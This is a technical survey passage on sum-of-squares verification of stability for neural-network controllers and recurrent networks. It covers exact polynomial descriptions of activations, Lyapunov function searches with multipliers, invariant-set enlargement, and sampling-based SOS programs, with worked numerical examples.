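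The scalar example needs b/a to stay above 1/4, but the sector's lower line, b = 0, allows the ratio to fall to 0. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) calls the global sector "often too coarse" and replaces this line with a steeper one that is valid only for inputs of limited size. This approach is suited to quadratic certificates.

### Activations that polynomials describe exactly

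For some activation functions no gap remains. Write v for the input and y for the output:

| Activation | Formula | Equations | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | y = max(0, v) | y(y − v) = 0 | y ≥ 0, y ≥ v |
| AlgSig | y = v/√(1 + v²) | y² + y²v² = v² | yv ≥ 0 |
| Softplus-like | y = v/2 + √(k + v²/4) | y(y − v) = k | y ≥ v/2 + √k |
| Tanh-like | y = cv/√(1 + c²v²) | s² = v² + 1/c², ys = v | s ≥ 1/c |

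In each row, the equations have more than one solution, and the inequalities rule out all but the correct one. For ReLU, the equation has solutions y = 0 and y = v, and the inequalities leave only the larger. Detailleur and colleagues include the constraint y ≥ 0, but Shen's version omits it and so also allows y = v at negative inputs.

Squaring AlgSig's formula gives its polynomial equation, which −v/√(1 + v²) also satisfies. The condition yv ≥ 0 removes this second branch. In the scalar example, the second branch would change the update to 1.2x + 0.8σ(x), which roughly doubles small states, so no proof is possible without the inequality.

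Detailleur and colleagues introduce the last two functions in the table. Softplus, ln(1 + eᵛ), is a smooth version of ReLU, and with k = (ln 2)² ≈ 0.48 the substitute equals softplus at v = 0. The substitute's equation is ReLU's with k instead of 0 on the right, so k controls how much the function rounds off ReLU's corner. The inequality keeps y above the tangent line at v = 0, though a tangent at any other point would also work.

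The tanh-like function is AlgSig with its input multiplied by c. Adding a lifting variable, s = √(v² + 1/c²), lowers the degree of the equations that describe it from four to two. Detailleur and colleagues plot the function with c = 1.171. At that value, its largest distance from tanh is about 0.044, compared with 0.074 for plain AlgSig, but its slope at the origin is 1.171 instead of 1. In the scalar example, the border of the region of attraction is at 3.91, compared with 3.87 for AlgSig and 4.00 for tanh.

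AlgSig also reduces the number of constraints. Shen counts five bounds per tanh, including the dynamic one, each with its own SOS multiplier. Each AlgSig requires one inequality and one equation, whose multiplier can have any sign. A 10-unit JANET has 20 activations, so the tanh version has 100 inequalities, while the AlgSig version has 20 inequalities and 20 equations.

AlgSig's equation is useful even for a network that has to keep tanh. For positive inputs, AlgSig is always below tanh, since tanh(a) equals AlgSig(sinh a) and sinh(a) is larger than a. By symmetry the reverse holds for negative inputs. So b = tanh(a) satisfies

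b² + a²b² ≥ a², ab ≥ 0.

Together with the sector inequality, this keeps b between AlgSig(a) and a. The ratio b/a is then at least 1/√(1 + a²), which tends to 1 near the origin and stays above 1/4 for |a| < √15. In the scalar example, V = x² decreases for every admitted b when |x| < 3.87, which covers 97% of the true interval. Four quadratic bounds could not certify any part of that interval. However, the new constraint has degree four, and the program still has to find the multipliers. Detailleur and colleagues also propose deriving bounds for tanh from their function, but leave the details to a later publication.

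Some stability questions remain unanswerable even with exact constraints. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, notes that no algorithm can decide asymptotic stability in every case, even for a linear system whose controller is a ReLU network. Exact constraints remove one source of failure, but others remain, such as a V whose degree is too low.

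### Does AlgSig make the network less accurate?

Exactness is of little use if networks with AlgSig perform badly. Shen trained networks with one layer of 128 units on four classification tasks: handwritten digits, the same digits with their pixels shuffled, film reviews, and heartbeat recordings. One version of JANET swapped tanh for AlgSig after training and kept the weights. Another made the swap and then trained further. The mean accuracies over ten runs, in percent, were:

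| Network | Digits | Shuffled digits | Reviews | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.9 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 85.4 |
| JANET with tanh | 98.3 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 87.9 |
| AlgSig, weights kept | 95.3 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 82.1 |
| AlgSig, trained further | 97.8 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 84.8 |

Without further training, the swap lowers performance by 1.9 to 5.8 percentage points. With further training, the network comes within a point of the original on both digit tasks, gains 1.6 points on reviews and loses 3.1 on heartbeats. Standard deviations were below 0.3 points on all tasks, so the loss on heartbeats is not noise. Shen says AlgSig does not sacrifice performance, which is fair for three of the four tasks. The gain on reviews may be partly due to the extra training, which the tanh network did not get.

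In all four tasks, the network classifies sequences. A network that models a physical system has to reproduce trajectories, and small errors can build up from step to step, so these accuracies are only indirect evidence for that use. An engineer training a new model can avoid the swap by using AlgSig from the start. AlgSig may also be faster, since Shen cites a preliminary report in which it took between a third and a sixth as long to evaluate as tanh.

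Shen also passes on a suggestion from Alexandre Megretski, a control theorist at MIT, to try the simpler function y = v/(1 + |v|). The constraints s² = v², s ≥ 0 and y(1 + s) = v, where s stands for |v|, describe it exactly too.

### Networks with an implicit layer

So far each activation's input has been an explicit function of the state. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, introduced a wider class in which activations can also feed one another within a single time step. With zero external input and no biases, a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is

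x⁺ = Ax + Bw, w = σ(Dw + Cx).

The vector w of activation outputs appears on both sides of the second equation, so evaluating the network requires solving that equation at every step. The name comes from picturing w as a fast process that reaches equilibrium before the slower state x changes.

If the matrix D is zero, this is the additive network. If D has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, each activation depends only on earlier ones, so the network can compute them in order, as a feedforward network with several layers does. Revay and colleagues found that this restricted form often works about as well as the full one and is simpler to run.

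*Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) notes that with a general D the equation may have no solution or several. A single ReLU neuron with D = 2 can have either problem. For example, w = max(0, 2w + 1) has no solution, and w = max(0, 2w − 1) has two, w = 0 and w = 1, which would make the network's next state ambiguous.

*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) gives a condition that rules this out. If every activation has a slope between 0 and 1, and some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

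2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ positive definite,

then w exists and is unique for every input. For a single neuron the condition reduces to D < 1, and the reason is easy to see. The function w − σ(Dw + v) then has a slope of at least 1 − D or at least 1, whichever is smaller, so it rises steadily from minus infinity to plus infinity and crosses zero exactly once. Matrices with entries only below the diagonal always satisfy the condition, if the entries of Λ shrink fast enough from one neuron to the next. The condition is linear in Λ, so a semidefinite program can check it.

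The slope requirement matters for the tanh-like function, whose steepest slope is c. When c = 1.171, the condition applies only after one moves the factor c into the weights, and a single neuron then needs D < 0.85. Detailleur and colleagues use c = 1 in their example of an implicit system.

Running the network requires solving for w numerically, but a polynomial description doesn't need the solution. Detailleur and colleagues substitute Dw + Cx for the input v in each activation's constraints. If the individual descriptions are exact and w is unique, only the true w satisfies the combined constraints. If some descriptions are only bounds, the combined constraints give a bound on the whole layer.

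A REN used as a controller also has an internal state, whereas the verification method was designed for controllers without memory. Detailleur and colleagues therefore move the memory into the system under control. They stack the plant's state and the network's state into one longer vector, and treat the activations w as extra control signals. The network's state update, which is linear in its state, the plant's state and w, becomes part of the plant's equations. The controller is then a memoryless map from the longer vector to w and the control signal. The rearranged loop has the same trajectories as the original, so a proof for either applies to both. A network that models a system by itself is the special case without a plant.

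The example is a mass on a spring with a damper, simulated by a scheme that defines the next state implicitly. Five neurons describe the closed loop exactly: two with identity activations for the next position and velocity, one tanh-like neuron for the damping force, and two softplus-like neurons for the controller. The program found a Lyapunov function of degree four that proves global stability. The controller has no memory, so the example tests the implicit layer but not how the method handles a network's internal state.

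Detailleur and colleagues count LSTMs among the RENs, citing Revay and colleagues. But Revay and colleagues do not list LSTMs as a special case, and their experiments use an LSTM as a competitor. A REN adds signals and passes them one by one through activations, while a gate multiplies two signals. One can build a product out of squares, but the slope of a square does not stay between 0 and 1, so the condition for a unique w would not apply. Whether an LSTM is a REN hardly matters for verification, because a product of lifting variables is already a polynomial, and Shen's treatment of JANET handles the gate directly.

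### Making tanh a state in continuous time

Some RNNs evolve continuously instead of in steps. The model that Musau and Johnson (2018), in *Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)*, set out as a challenge for verification tools has, without inputs or biases, the form

u̇ = −u/T + W tanh(u),

where T is a time constant and W holds the connection weights. They tried two established tools for computing reachable sets, Flow\* and C2E2, on a five-neuron network of this type and on another that models a pendulum. Neither tool could cope with the models.

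In continuous time there is a way to remove tanh without any bounds. The slope of tanh at any point is 1 minus its value squared. With z = tanh(u), the chain rule therefore gives

u̇ = −u/T + Wz, ż = (1 − z²) ⊙ u̇.

This is a polynomial system of degree three in u and z. *Verisig* (2018) uses a similar property of the logistic function to turn a neural network controller into a system of polynomial differential equations, which it then passes to Flow\*. Adding variables can lower the degree further. For example, *Discovering Polynomial and Quadratic Structure in Nonlinear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) converts a one-state model with a logistic activation into a quadratic system with two states. Discrete-time networks have no counterpart to this method, because their states jump and the chain rule does not apply.

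The larger system contains the network's trajectories and many others. Differentiating z = tanh(u) removes the condition that fixes the starting value of z, so any trajectory with z = tanh(u + k), for a constant k, satisfies the same equations. Each k corresponds to a network with the same weights but a different bias inside tanh, and only k = 0 gives the original network.

This loss is serious for a stability proof because the larger system is at rest wherever u = TWz, where both u̇ and ż are zero. With n neurons, these equilibria form an n-dimensional linear subspace, so some lie arbitrarily close to the origin. The origin of the larger system is therefore not asymptotically stable, and no Lyapunov function can decrease at every nonzero point around it.

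The proof therefore has to exclude points where z differs from tanh(u), and polynomials can do this only with bounds. The continuous-time counterpart of the scalar example is ẋ = 0.2x − 0.8 tanh(x), which has the same equilibria, 0 and about ±4.00. Its larger system has an equilibrium at every point on the line z = x/4. All points on this line near the origin satisfy Shen's four static constraints, so the constraints fail here as they did in discrete time. The lower bound from AlgSig excludes the line for 0 < |x| < √15.

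## Searching for a Lyapunov function with multipliers

Once polynomials describe the activations, a single sum-of-squares program can search for a Lyapunov function V together with the multipliers that prove V is valid. The published formulations differ mainly in what V may depend on and how they confine the proof to a region around the equilibrium. Confining the proof is the riskier step, because a careless formulation can certify an unstable system as stable.

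### The program for a tanh network

For networks with tanh, Shen looks for V and its level ρ together. The program maximises ρ such that

- the multipliers l₁, …, l_k and m are SOS, and
- −ΔV + l₁q₁ + … + l_kq_k + m(V − ρ) is SOS.

Here ΔV is the change in V over one step, a polynomial in the state and the lifting variables. Each q is one of the activation bounds from the previous section, written so that it is zero or negative wherever the lifting variable has its true value.

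This is the S-procedure with the signs reversed. At any state of the real network with V ≤ ρ, V − ρ and every q are at most zero, so the terms after −ΔV are also at most zero. Since the total is never negative, −ΔV cannot be negative either.

This short form omits the positivity of V, the scale of V and the small margin in |x|², all of which a working program needs. Without them, setting V and all multipliers to zero satisfies the short form for every ρ.

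Shen also lists the dynamic bound among the q's, but that bound adds a multiple of a·tanh(a) to V. The multiple must be constant, because otherwise it would change from one step to the next. The certified region must then be a sublevel set of the combined function, not of V alone.

The scalar network x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8σ(x) with AlgSig shows how the terms fit together. Write y for σ(x) and s for √(1+x²), so that s² = 1 + x², ys = x and s ≥ 1. With V = x², these equations turn the drop into

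−ΔV = x² − (1.2x − 0.8y)² = 1.92y²(s − 1) + 0.44y²(21/11 − x²).

Each term on the right is a square times a factor that is non-negative when x² ≤ 21/11, and the term with s − 1 is positive for every nonzero x. In Shen's notation, q is 1 − s, its multiplier l is 1.92y², m is 0.44y² and ρ is 21/11. The total is then zero, which counts as SOS.

This certificate covers |x| ≤ 1.38, while the true boundary is at |x| = 3.87. No larger level can be certified if each multiplier is a constant times y². For the same V, Putinar's theorem guarantees that suitable multipliers of higher degree exist for every level below the true limit of 15. The choice of multipliers can therefore affect how much of the region a program recovers, even when V is ideal.

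The multipliers also make the program larger. For the 10-unit JANET, the 80 static bounds and the sublevel set need one multiplier each, 81 in total. If each multiplier is a full quadratic in the 30 variables, they add about 40,000 unknowns to the 123,000 in the main Gram matrix, and matching coefficients gives 46,376 equations.

As in any regional search, m multiplies both V and ρ, so the program is bilinear. Shen alternates between the unknowns and notes that a good V from another source would make the alternation unnecessary.

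### Letting V depend on the activations

In Shen's program the static bounds go with a V that depends on the state alone. Korda also lets V depend on the lifting variables. A network with one ReLU neuron shows what this adds:

x⁺ = −x/2 − max(0, x).

A positive state x moves to −1.5x and then to 0.75x, so the network converges to zero even though every step from a positive state increases the state's magnitude. No polynomial V in x alone can be a Lyapunov function for this network. Near zero, the lowest-degree term of V dominates, and it must have an even power and a positive coefficient for V to be positive on both sides of zero. V therefore increases when a small positive x moves to −1.5x.

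With λ = max(0, x), the function V = x² + 2λ² works. It equals 3x² for positive states and x² for negative ones, and each step multiplies it by 0.75. Although V is piecewise in x, it is a single quadratic in x and λ.

Korda's setting is a polynomial system x⁺ = f(x, u) with a neural network that computes the control signal u from x. The conditions on V are

V(x, u, λ) ≥ 0 and V(x, u, λ) − V(x⁺, u⁺, λ⁺) ≥ |x|².

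The constraints have to describe the network at both steps. Suppose that g ≥ 0 and h = 0 describe it now, and g⁺ ≥ 0 and h⁺ = 0 describe it one step later. The program then looks for a V such that

V − V⁺ − |x|² = σ₀ + σ₁g + σ₂g⁺ + p₁h + p₂h⁺ + p₃(x⁺ − f(x, u)),

where the σ's are SOS and the p's are arbitrary polynomials. A similar identity, with constraints for the current step only, proves that V is non-negative. These conditions concern the whole state space, so there is no unknown sublevel set. No two unknowns multiply each other, and one SDP can find V and all the multipliers at once.

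For the one-neuron network, four times the V above meets the required rate of decrease. With n = λ − x, the constraints reduce the left-hand side of the identity to

2λ² + 2(n − 2λ⁺)² + 24λλ⁺.

The last term is non-negative because λ and λ⁺ are both ReLU outputs. It is a product of two inequalities, one from each step. A single inequality such as λ ≥ 0 with a constant multiplier would add only a linear term, which doesn't help in a quadratic certificate. Detailleur and colleagues include such products of inequalities among their constraints and give each its own SOS multiplier.

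Korda proves that if a continuous V meets the conditions, every trajectory converges to the origin. Adding up the decreases along a trajectory gives

|x₀|² + |x₁|² + … + |x_N|² ≤ V at the start − V at the end ≤ V at the start.

The sum stays bounded however long the trajectory is, so x_t tends to zero. The proof does not need V to be zero at the origin. For asymptotic stability, the controller must also be continuous, and if V uses the lifting variables, they must be continuous functions of x. ReLU networks meet both requirements.

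A converse theorem guarantees, under two conditions, that a polynomial Lyapunov function V(x) exists on any bounded closed set. The controller's output must change at a bounded rate, and some twice continuously differentiable function W must satisfy W ≥ |x|² and fall by at least |x|² at every step. The theorem guarantees a V with these same two properties. The proof approximates W by a polynomial to within ε|x|². If one step of the system multiplies the distance from the origin by at most L, the polynomial still falls by at least (1 − ε(1 + L²))|x|², which is positive when ε is small enough.

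Korda could not show that exponential stability guarantees such a W, and the one-neuron network is a counterexample. It converges exponentially fast, but a smooth W would be approximately a multiple of x² near its minimum at zero, so it would increase when the state moves from x to −1.5x. For ReLU networks, it can therefore be necessary to let V depend on the activations.

There is also no way to compute in advance how high the degrees must go. If one could compute a sufficient degree from the weights, solving programs up to that degree would decide stability, which Korda proved undecidable. The proof starts from the system x⁺ = sat(Dx), where sat clips each entry to between −1 and 1 and D is a matrix with rational entries. Since sat(x) = max(0, x+1) − max(0, x−1) − 1, a ReLU network can reproduce it. The system sat(Dx) is itself a recurrent network without input, so the result applies to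 RNNs as well as to controllers.

In experiments, the programs did better than this worst case suggests. Korda generated random stable systems with linear plants and ReLU controllers, used a quadratic V, and kept every polynomial in the program at degree two. The SDP certified every stable system and was infeasible for every unstable one. With one hidden layer, the solver took the following times in seconds:

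| States | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 3.85 | 59.04 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 10.95 | 31.77 | – |
| 30 | 1.38 | 15.41 | 59.42 | – |
| 50 | 45.77 | – | – | – |

A dash means that the software needed more than two hours to translate the problem into an SDP alone. The times exclude this translation, which sometimes took longer than solving the SDP. No test combined the most states with the most neurons, since the 50-state system had 10 neurons and the 500-neuron controller had 10 states. A deeper controller, with 10 states and 30 layers of 20 neurons, took 16.2 seconds.

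Korda presents these runs as a proof of concept. The random systems may also be easier than they look. They started with a plant matrix that shrinks every vector, and a change of coordinates then hid this property. Such a change turns one quadratic function into another, so it doesn't make a quadratic V less suitable.

### Nonlinear plants in continuous time

The plants in Korda's tests were linear, though the theory covers polynomial ones. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, analyze nonlinear plants with feedforward neural controllers in continuous time. This avoids the high degrees that come from substituting the next state into V. Their V depends only on the plant's state z, must be positive away from the origin, and must satisfy

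−∇V·f − Σ p_kd_k − Σ s_ig_i − Σ t_jh_j is SOS.

The constraints d_k ≥ 0 describe a region D chosen in advance, such as a box. The g's and h's describe the controller, and the multipliers p and s must be SOS.

The region also limits the ranges of the plant's states, from which interval arithmetic gives a range for the input of every neuron. This range permits the steeper lower sector line mentioned earlier. Newton and Papachristodoulou also use constraints on pairs of neurons, based on the slope of tanh between two points. The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 300 for a network with 25 neurons.

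If the program fails, the procedure shrinks D and tries again. If it succeeds, V decreases throughout D, but D itself need not lie in the region of attraction because trajectories may leave it. A further program looks for the largest γ for which

|z|ᵏ(V − γ) + p·d is SOS,

where p is SOS, k is an even number and D is the set where d ≥ 0. Outside D, d is negative, so V must be at least γ there. The set where V < γ therefore lies inside D and is an inner estimate.

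Their test on the Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, shows the benefit of treating the plant's nonlinearity exactly. The controller had two layers of two ReLU neurons. They proved global stability with a quartic V and quadratic multipliers. When they replaced the cubic spring term with a sector bound, they could prove stability only within a circle of radius 0.2. The discrete-time version of the global problem was too large to solve. But the oscillator is globally stable even without a controller, so this was a fairly easy test.

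Another plant has three states and polynomial equations, and is unstable without control. For a controller with five layers of five tanh neurons, a quadratic V gave a region that Newton and Papachristodoulou describe as a good approximation of the true one, which they found by exhaustive search. They do not report what fraction of the true region it covers.

The last plant is an inverted pendulum, again with a controller of 25 tanh neurons. They replaced the sine in its equations with a bounded extra variable and searched for a quartic V on a box with angles up to 0.3 radians and angular speeds up to 1.4 radians per second. The resulting region was visibly larger than those from an earlier method based on quadratic constraints. They also tried Korda's method, but it found no solution. With a quadratic V and a smaller box, they proved stability for every pendulum length from 0.2 to 0.8 metres.

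### When a decreasing function proves nothing

Korda remarks that adding the constraints that define a chosen region Q makes the global results local. The program stays convex because Q is fixed and V is the only unknown in the decrease condition. But the convergence proof sums the decreases in V along a whole trajectory, and V no longer has to decrease once the trajectory leaves Q. Detailleur and colleagues show with a one-line example that the local program can then succeed on an unstable system.

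The system is x⁺ = 2x, which doubles the state at every step, and Q is the set where x² ≤ 1/4. Take

V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5.

V is SOS, and its drop over one step is

V(x) − V(2x) = 4.8x² − 3x⁴.

This is more than x² at every nonzero point of Q, so V meets the decrease condition. A multiplier of x⁴ for the constraint 1/4 − x² ≥ 0 gives an SOS proof:

V(x) − V(2x) − x² − x⁴(1/4 − x²) = 3.8x² − 3.25x⁴ + x⁶,

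and the right-hand side is SOS. Every condition in the local program holds, and yet every trajectory except the one at zero diverges.

The shape of V explains the result. V peaks at 3.2 at the origin and falls to zero at x = ±2, so it decreases because the state is moving away from the equilibrium. A trajectory that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.8 after three steps and has left Q by then. V is non-negative, as the program requires, but Lyapunov's theorem requires V to be smallest at the origin.

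Fitting a sublevel set afterwards reveals the problem if we also check that the set contains the origin. Any sublevel set that contains the origin has a level of at least 3.2, so it includes every x with x² ≤ 8 and cannot fit inside Q. Detailleur and colleagues therefore list three parts to a valid local proof: a V that decreases on Q, a level γ whose sublevel set lies in Q, and a check that V at the origin is below γ.

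The check rejects a bad V but does not help find a good one. The program that finds V runs before the level set is chosen, so it may return a function with a peak at the origin even when a suitable one exists. One can either exclude such functions from the search or prove directly that trajectories do not leave Q.

### Keeping the minimum at the origin

Earlier work excluded unsuitable functions by using only quadratics V = xᵀPx with P positive definite. Detailleur and colleagues allow a larger family in which V may depend on the activations. Each function in this family is the sum of a positive definite quadratic in x and terms that are non-negative and vanish at the equilibrium.

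Some of these terms are squares of polynomials that are zero at the equilibrium. Others are the activation inequalities multiplied by SOS polynomials. If an inequality g ≥ 0 holds with equality at the equilibrium, any SOS multiplier is allowed because g is already smallest there. If g is positive at the equilibrium, the multiplier must be zero there.

A ReLU neuron with output φ = max(0, x₁ − 1) is zero at the origin, so V may contain any positive multiple of φ. This term stays zero until x₁ reaches 1 and then rises linearly, which lets V change shape where the neuron switches on. The left side of the neuron's other inequality, φ − x₁ + 1 ≥ 0, equals 1 at the origin, so a constant multiple of it would not vanish there.

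After finding V, one still fits its largest sublevel set inside Q. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for a small two-wheeled balancing robot. Its motors can take at most 2 volts, so no controller can recover from every state. A ReLU network imitates a controller that was too slow for the onboard computer.

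They took the shape of Q from the linear approximation and enlarged it until the program could no longer find a V. This proved local stability and gave an inner estimate of the region of attraction. On the physical robot, the network balanced and followed a moving target better than a standard linear controller, but the proof applies to a four-state linear model of the robot.

Even when V has its minimum in the right place, this approach can certify too small a region. The program for V allows any V that decreases on Q, however small the eventual sublevel set. If the level sets of V are long and thin, they may touch the edge of Q at a low level, leaving most of Q uncertified.

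### Proving invariance in the same program

To avoid the sublevel set of V altogether, Detailleur and colleagues make Q itself the inner estimate. They write it as

Q = {x : σ_q(x) ≤ α},

where σ_q is an SOS polynomial that is zero at the equilibrium and may also depend on the activations. The number α and the polynomial σ_q are now unknowns. Besides the decrease of V on Q, the program has to prove that σ_q(x⁺) ≤ α whenever σ_q(x) ≤ α. This makes Q an invariant set, and multipliers prove it in the same way as they prove the decrease.

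When Q is invariant, V only needs to be continuous and non-negative, and to decrease by at least |x|² at each step from Q. A trajectory that starts in Q stays there, so the decreases add up as in Korda's proof and the state converges.

To prove stability, Detailleur and colleagues show that V automatically has its minimum over Q at the origin. Any point of Q with |x|² > V(0) has V(x) ≥ |x|² > V(0), so the minimum must occur among the remaining points, which form a closed, bounded set. If it occurred at some x other than the origin, the next state would also lie in Q and have a smaller V, a contradiction. Subtracting V(0) from V then gives an ordinary Lyapunov function.

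The program now excludes the doubling system. No bounded set with the origin in its interior is invariant when every step doubles the state, so no V makes the program feasible for any such Q.

Q and V can also have different shapes. V may have a term for each neuron, while σ_q stays a simple polynomial in the state. But α and σ_q multiply some of the unknown multipliers, so the program is no longer convex.

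### Enlarging the set step by step

Detailleur and colleagues solve the nonconvex program by alternation, in an order that keeps every intermediate result valid:

1. Linearise the system at the origin and find a quadratic xᵀPx that decreases for the linear approximation. Set σ_q = xᵀPx, choose a small α, and solve for V and all the multipliers.
2. Keep σ_q fixed and increase α by a line search, solving again for V and the multipliers at each value.
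3. Fix the multipliers that appear in products with α and σ_q. Solve for a new σ_q and a new V, and again increase α by a line search. Require the new σ_q to be no larger than the old one at every point where the old one is at most α.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when a full round increases α by less than a chosen amount.

The set cannot shrink in step 2, because raising α with σ_q fixed only adds points. In step 3, the new σ_q is no larger than the old one and the new α is no smaller, so any x that satisfied σ_q(x) ≤ α before the step still satisfies it afterward. Without the extra requirement, σ_q could grow by more than α, and the set could lose points.

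Each line search starts from the previous solution, so one can stop at any time and keep the last set as a valid estimate. As with the ordinary alternation, the final set may not be the largest that the chosen polynomials could certify.

### Imitating a predictive controller

Detailleur and colleagues test the algorithm on a plant with two states:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂, x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1·sat(u).

The control signal can change x₂ by at most 0.1 per step. Once |x₂| reaches 2, its 5% growth per step is at least that large and no controller can bring the state back, so any proof has to be regional.

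The network imitates a model predictive controller, which plans ten steps ahead at every time step. It has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons and was trained on 62,500 samples of the controller's behaviour. After training, an adjustment to the output layer put the equilibrium exactly at the origin, and two more ReLU neurons limited the output to between −1 and 1. All activations are ReLUs, so the polynomial description is exact.

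The algorithm started at α = 0.1 with a quadratic σ_q, used a selection of polynomials up to degree six, and let σ_q become quartic in the two states. The certified set grew each round, reaching α = 2.84 after seven rounds, when the run ended because the solver reported step 3 as infeasible. This should not happen in exact arithmetic, and Detailleur and colleagues attribute it to the numerical tolerance.

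The final set is smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller can find a plan, but it contains some states outside that set. The network therefore provably stabilises the system from some states that the original controller could not handle. Detailleur and colleagues think the final set's shape reflects the starting quadratic, which they chose without knowledge of the system. They do not compare the final set's area with that of the true region of attraction.

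The published numbers are solver output, not yet an exact proof. The Gram matrix printed for σ_q has a zero on the diagonal for the constant monomial but nonzero entries of up to about 10⁻⁵ elsewhere in the same row, so it can't be positive semidefinite. These entries are small enough to look like rounding errors, but an exact proof would require removing them and checking all the conditions again.

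### From controllers to recurrent models

None of these three sets of tests used a trained recurrent model. Korda tested random feedforward controllers, and Newton and Papachristodoulou tested trained feedforward controllers. Detailleur and colleagues verified feedforward ReLU controllers and the implicit mass-spring-damper loop described earlier, whose weights came from the system's equations rather than from training.

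The mathematics also applies to RNNs, but the size of the program is a harder problem. For the 10-unit JANET, a description of two successive steps has 60 variables. With all monomials included, the Gram matrix has 1,891 rows for a degree-four certificate and 39,711 for a degree-six one. When V depends on the state alone, the degree-four matrix has 496 rows. Detailleur and colleagues used a sparse selection of monomials in their degree-six example, even though it had only two states and 12 neurons. They name large SDPs as the main computational challenge and suggest solving them approximately with stochastic gradient descent.

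## Checking only where the Lyapunov function stops decreasing

The programs described so far prove that V decreases at every state in a region, and the multipliers that restrict the proof to that region make the programs much larger. If V is already known, it is enough to check the states where V neither rises nor falls, as Shen and Tedrake (2020) do in *Sampling Quotient-Ring Sum-of-Squares Programs for Scalable Verification of Nonlinear Systems*. Apart from the equilibrium, these states usually form a surface around it, and V decreases wherever its value is below its minimum on that surface.

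### Why the surface is enough

Let ΔV(x) = V(f(x)) − V(x). Suppose that ΔV is negative close to the origin, and that for some level ρ

ΔV(x) = 0 implies V(x) ≥ ρ or x = 0.

Let C be the connected piece of the set {V < ρ} that contains the origin. Then ΔV is negative at every nonzero point of C. Suppose instead that ΔV were positive at some point b in C. Some path inside C connects b to a point near the origin where ΔV is negative, without passing through the origin. ΔV is continuous, so it is zero somewhere on the path. That point is nonzero and has V < ρ, which contradicts the assumption.

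Shen and Tedrake prove this for continuous time, where a trajectory cannot leave C without crossing its boundary. Shen adds the version for discrete time, where continuity of f prevents a state from jumping from C to another piece of {V < ρ}. The image of C under f is connected, contains f(0) = 0, and lies in {V < ρ} because V does not increase, so it is part of C. If C is bounded, the earlier convergence proof applies, and C is an inner estimate of the region of attraction. Shen states the result for the whole sublevel set, but the proof covers only C, the piece around the origin. For a quadratic V, the two are the same because the sublevel set is a single ellipsoid.

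Shen and Tedrake ensure that V decreases near the origin by requiring the Hessian of V̇ to be negative definite there. In discrete time, a quadratic V = xᵀPx from the equation MᵀPM − P = −Q meets this condition automatically, since ΔV is approximately −xᵀQx for small x.

### One program without a line search

The condition on ΔV is an equation, so its multiplier λ can have any sign. The program maximises ρ such that

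|x|²ᵈ(V − ρ) − λΔV is SOS,

where d is a fixed positive integer. Wherever ΔV = 0 and x ≠ 0, this forces V ≥ ρ.

The factor |x|²ᵈ is included because ΔV is also zero at the origin. Without it, the expression at the origin would be −ρ, so the largest feasible ρ would be zero. The factor makes the expression zero at the origin for every ρ and leaves the sign of V − ρ unchanged everywhere else.

ρ now multiplies only the fixed polynomial |x|²ᵈ, so one SDP finds both ρ and λ. The online course notes *Underactuated Robotics* trace this formulation to an example in Pablo Parrilo's 2000 thesis and illustrate it with the continuous-time system ẋ = −x + x³. With V = x², the rate of change of V is 2x²(x² − 1). Setting λ = ½ reduces the expression to (1 − ρ)x², which is SOS for ρ ≤ 1. This bound is exact because the true region of attraction is |x| < 1.

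### Sums of squares on a variety

Shen and Tedrake then remove λ as well. A variety is the set of all solutions, real and complex, of a system of polynomial equations. A polynomial p is SOS on a variety if some SOS polynomial F has the same value as p at every point of it. The two may differ elsewhere. On the circle s² + c² = 1, for example,

1 − c = ½(1 − c)² + ½s²,

so 1 − c is SOS on the circle, although it is negative at c = 2. In the stability problem, the variety is the set where ΔV = 0, and p is |x|²ᵈ(V − ρ).

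The algebraic way to set up such a program uses a Gröbner basis, a special set of equations for the variety that makes it possible to tell when two polynomials agree on it. Computing one is often too expensive. Cifuentes and Parrilo (2015), in *Sampling Algebraic Varieties for Sum of Squares Programs*, replace it with random points. If u(x) is the vector of monomials and F = uᵀQu, each point z on the variety gives one linear equation for the Gram matrix,

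u(z)ᵀQu(z) = p(z).

The solver matches values at the points instead of coefficients, so there is no need to expand p. Each equation involves a matrix of rank one, or at most two if z is complex. Interior-point solvers can use this to reduce their most computationally demanding step from about N⁴ operations to N³, where N is the number of rows of Q. The points can also be used to identify which monomials are redundant on the variety, so Q can be made smaller. On an optimisation problem over 10-by-8 matrices with orthonormal columns, Cifuentes and Parrilo's sampled program took 5 seconds, the version with multipliers took 124 seconds, and the Gröbner basis computation ran out of memory.

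### How many points a proof needs

Finitely many points can be enough because the degree is bounded, just as two points determine a straight line. Let D be the dimension of the space of polynomials that F can come from, treating polynomials that agree on the variety as the same. For polynomials of degree at most two on the circle, D is 5, because s² + c² = 1 makes one of the six monomials redundant. Cifuentes and Parrilo prove that D random real points, or D/2 random complex ones, are enough if the variety is a single piece. Any polynomial in the space that vanishes at all these points then vanishes on the whole variety, so p and F agree everywhere on it.

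A variety with several pieces needs enough sample points on each piece. Cifuentes and Parrilo give the example of the variety y² = 1, which consists of the lines y = 1 and y = −1, and the polynomial p = x² − y + 1. If all the samples have y = 1, the polynomial F = x² matches p at every sample, however many there are, but at (0, −1) p is 2 and F is 0.

D is usually unknown in advance, so the method adds points until new equations become redundant. It then compares p and F at a fresh random point. These random tests are correct with probability one in exact arithmetic but have a small chance of error in floating-point arithmetic. If ΔV = 0 is the only equation, one can also check exactly by dividing p − F by ΔV and confirming that the remainder is zero.

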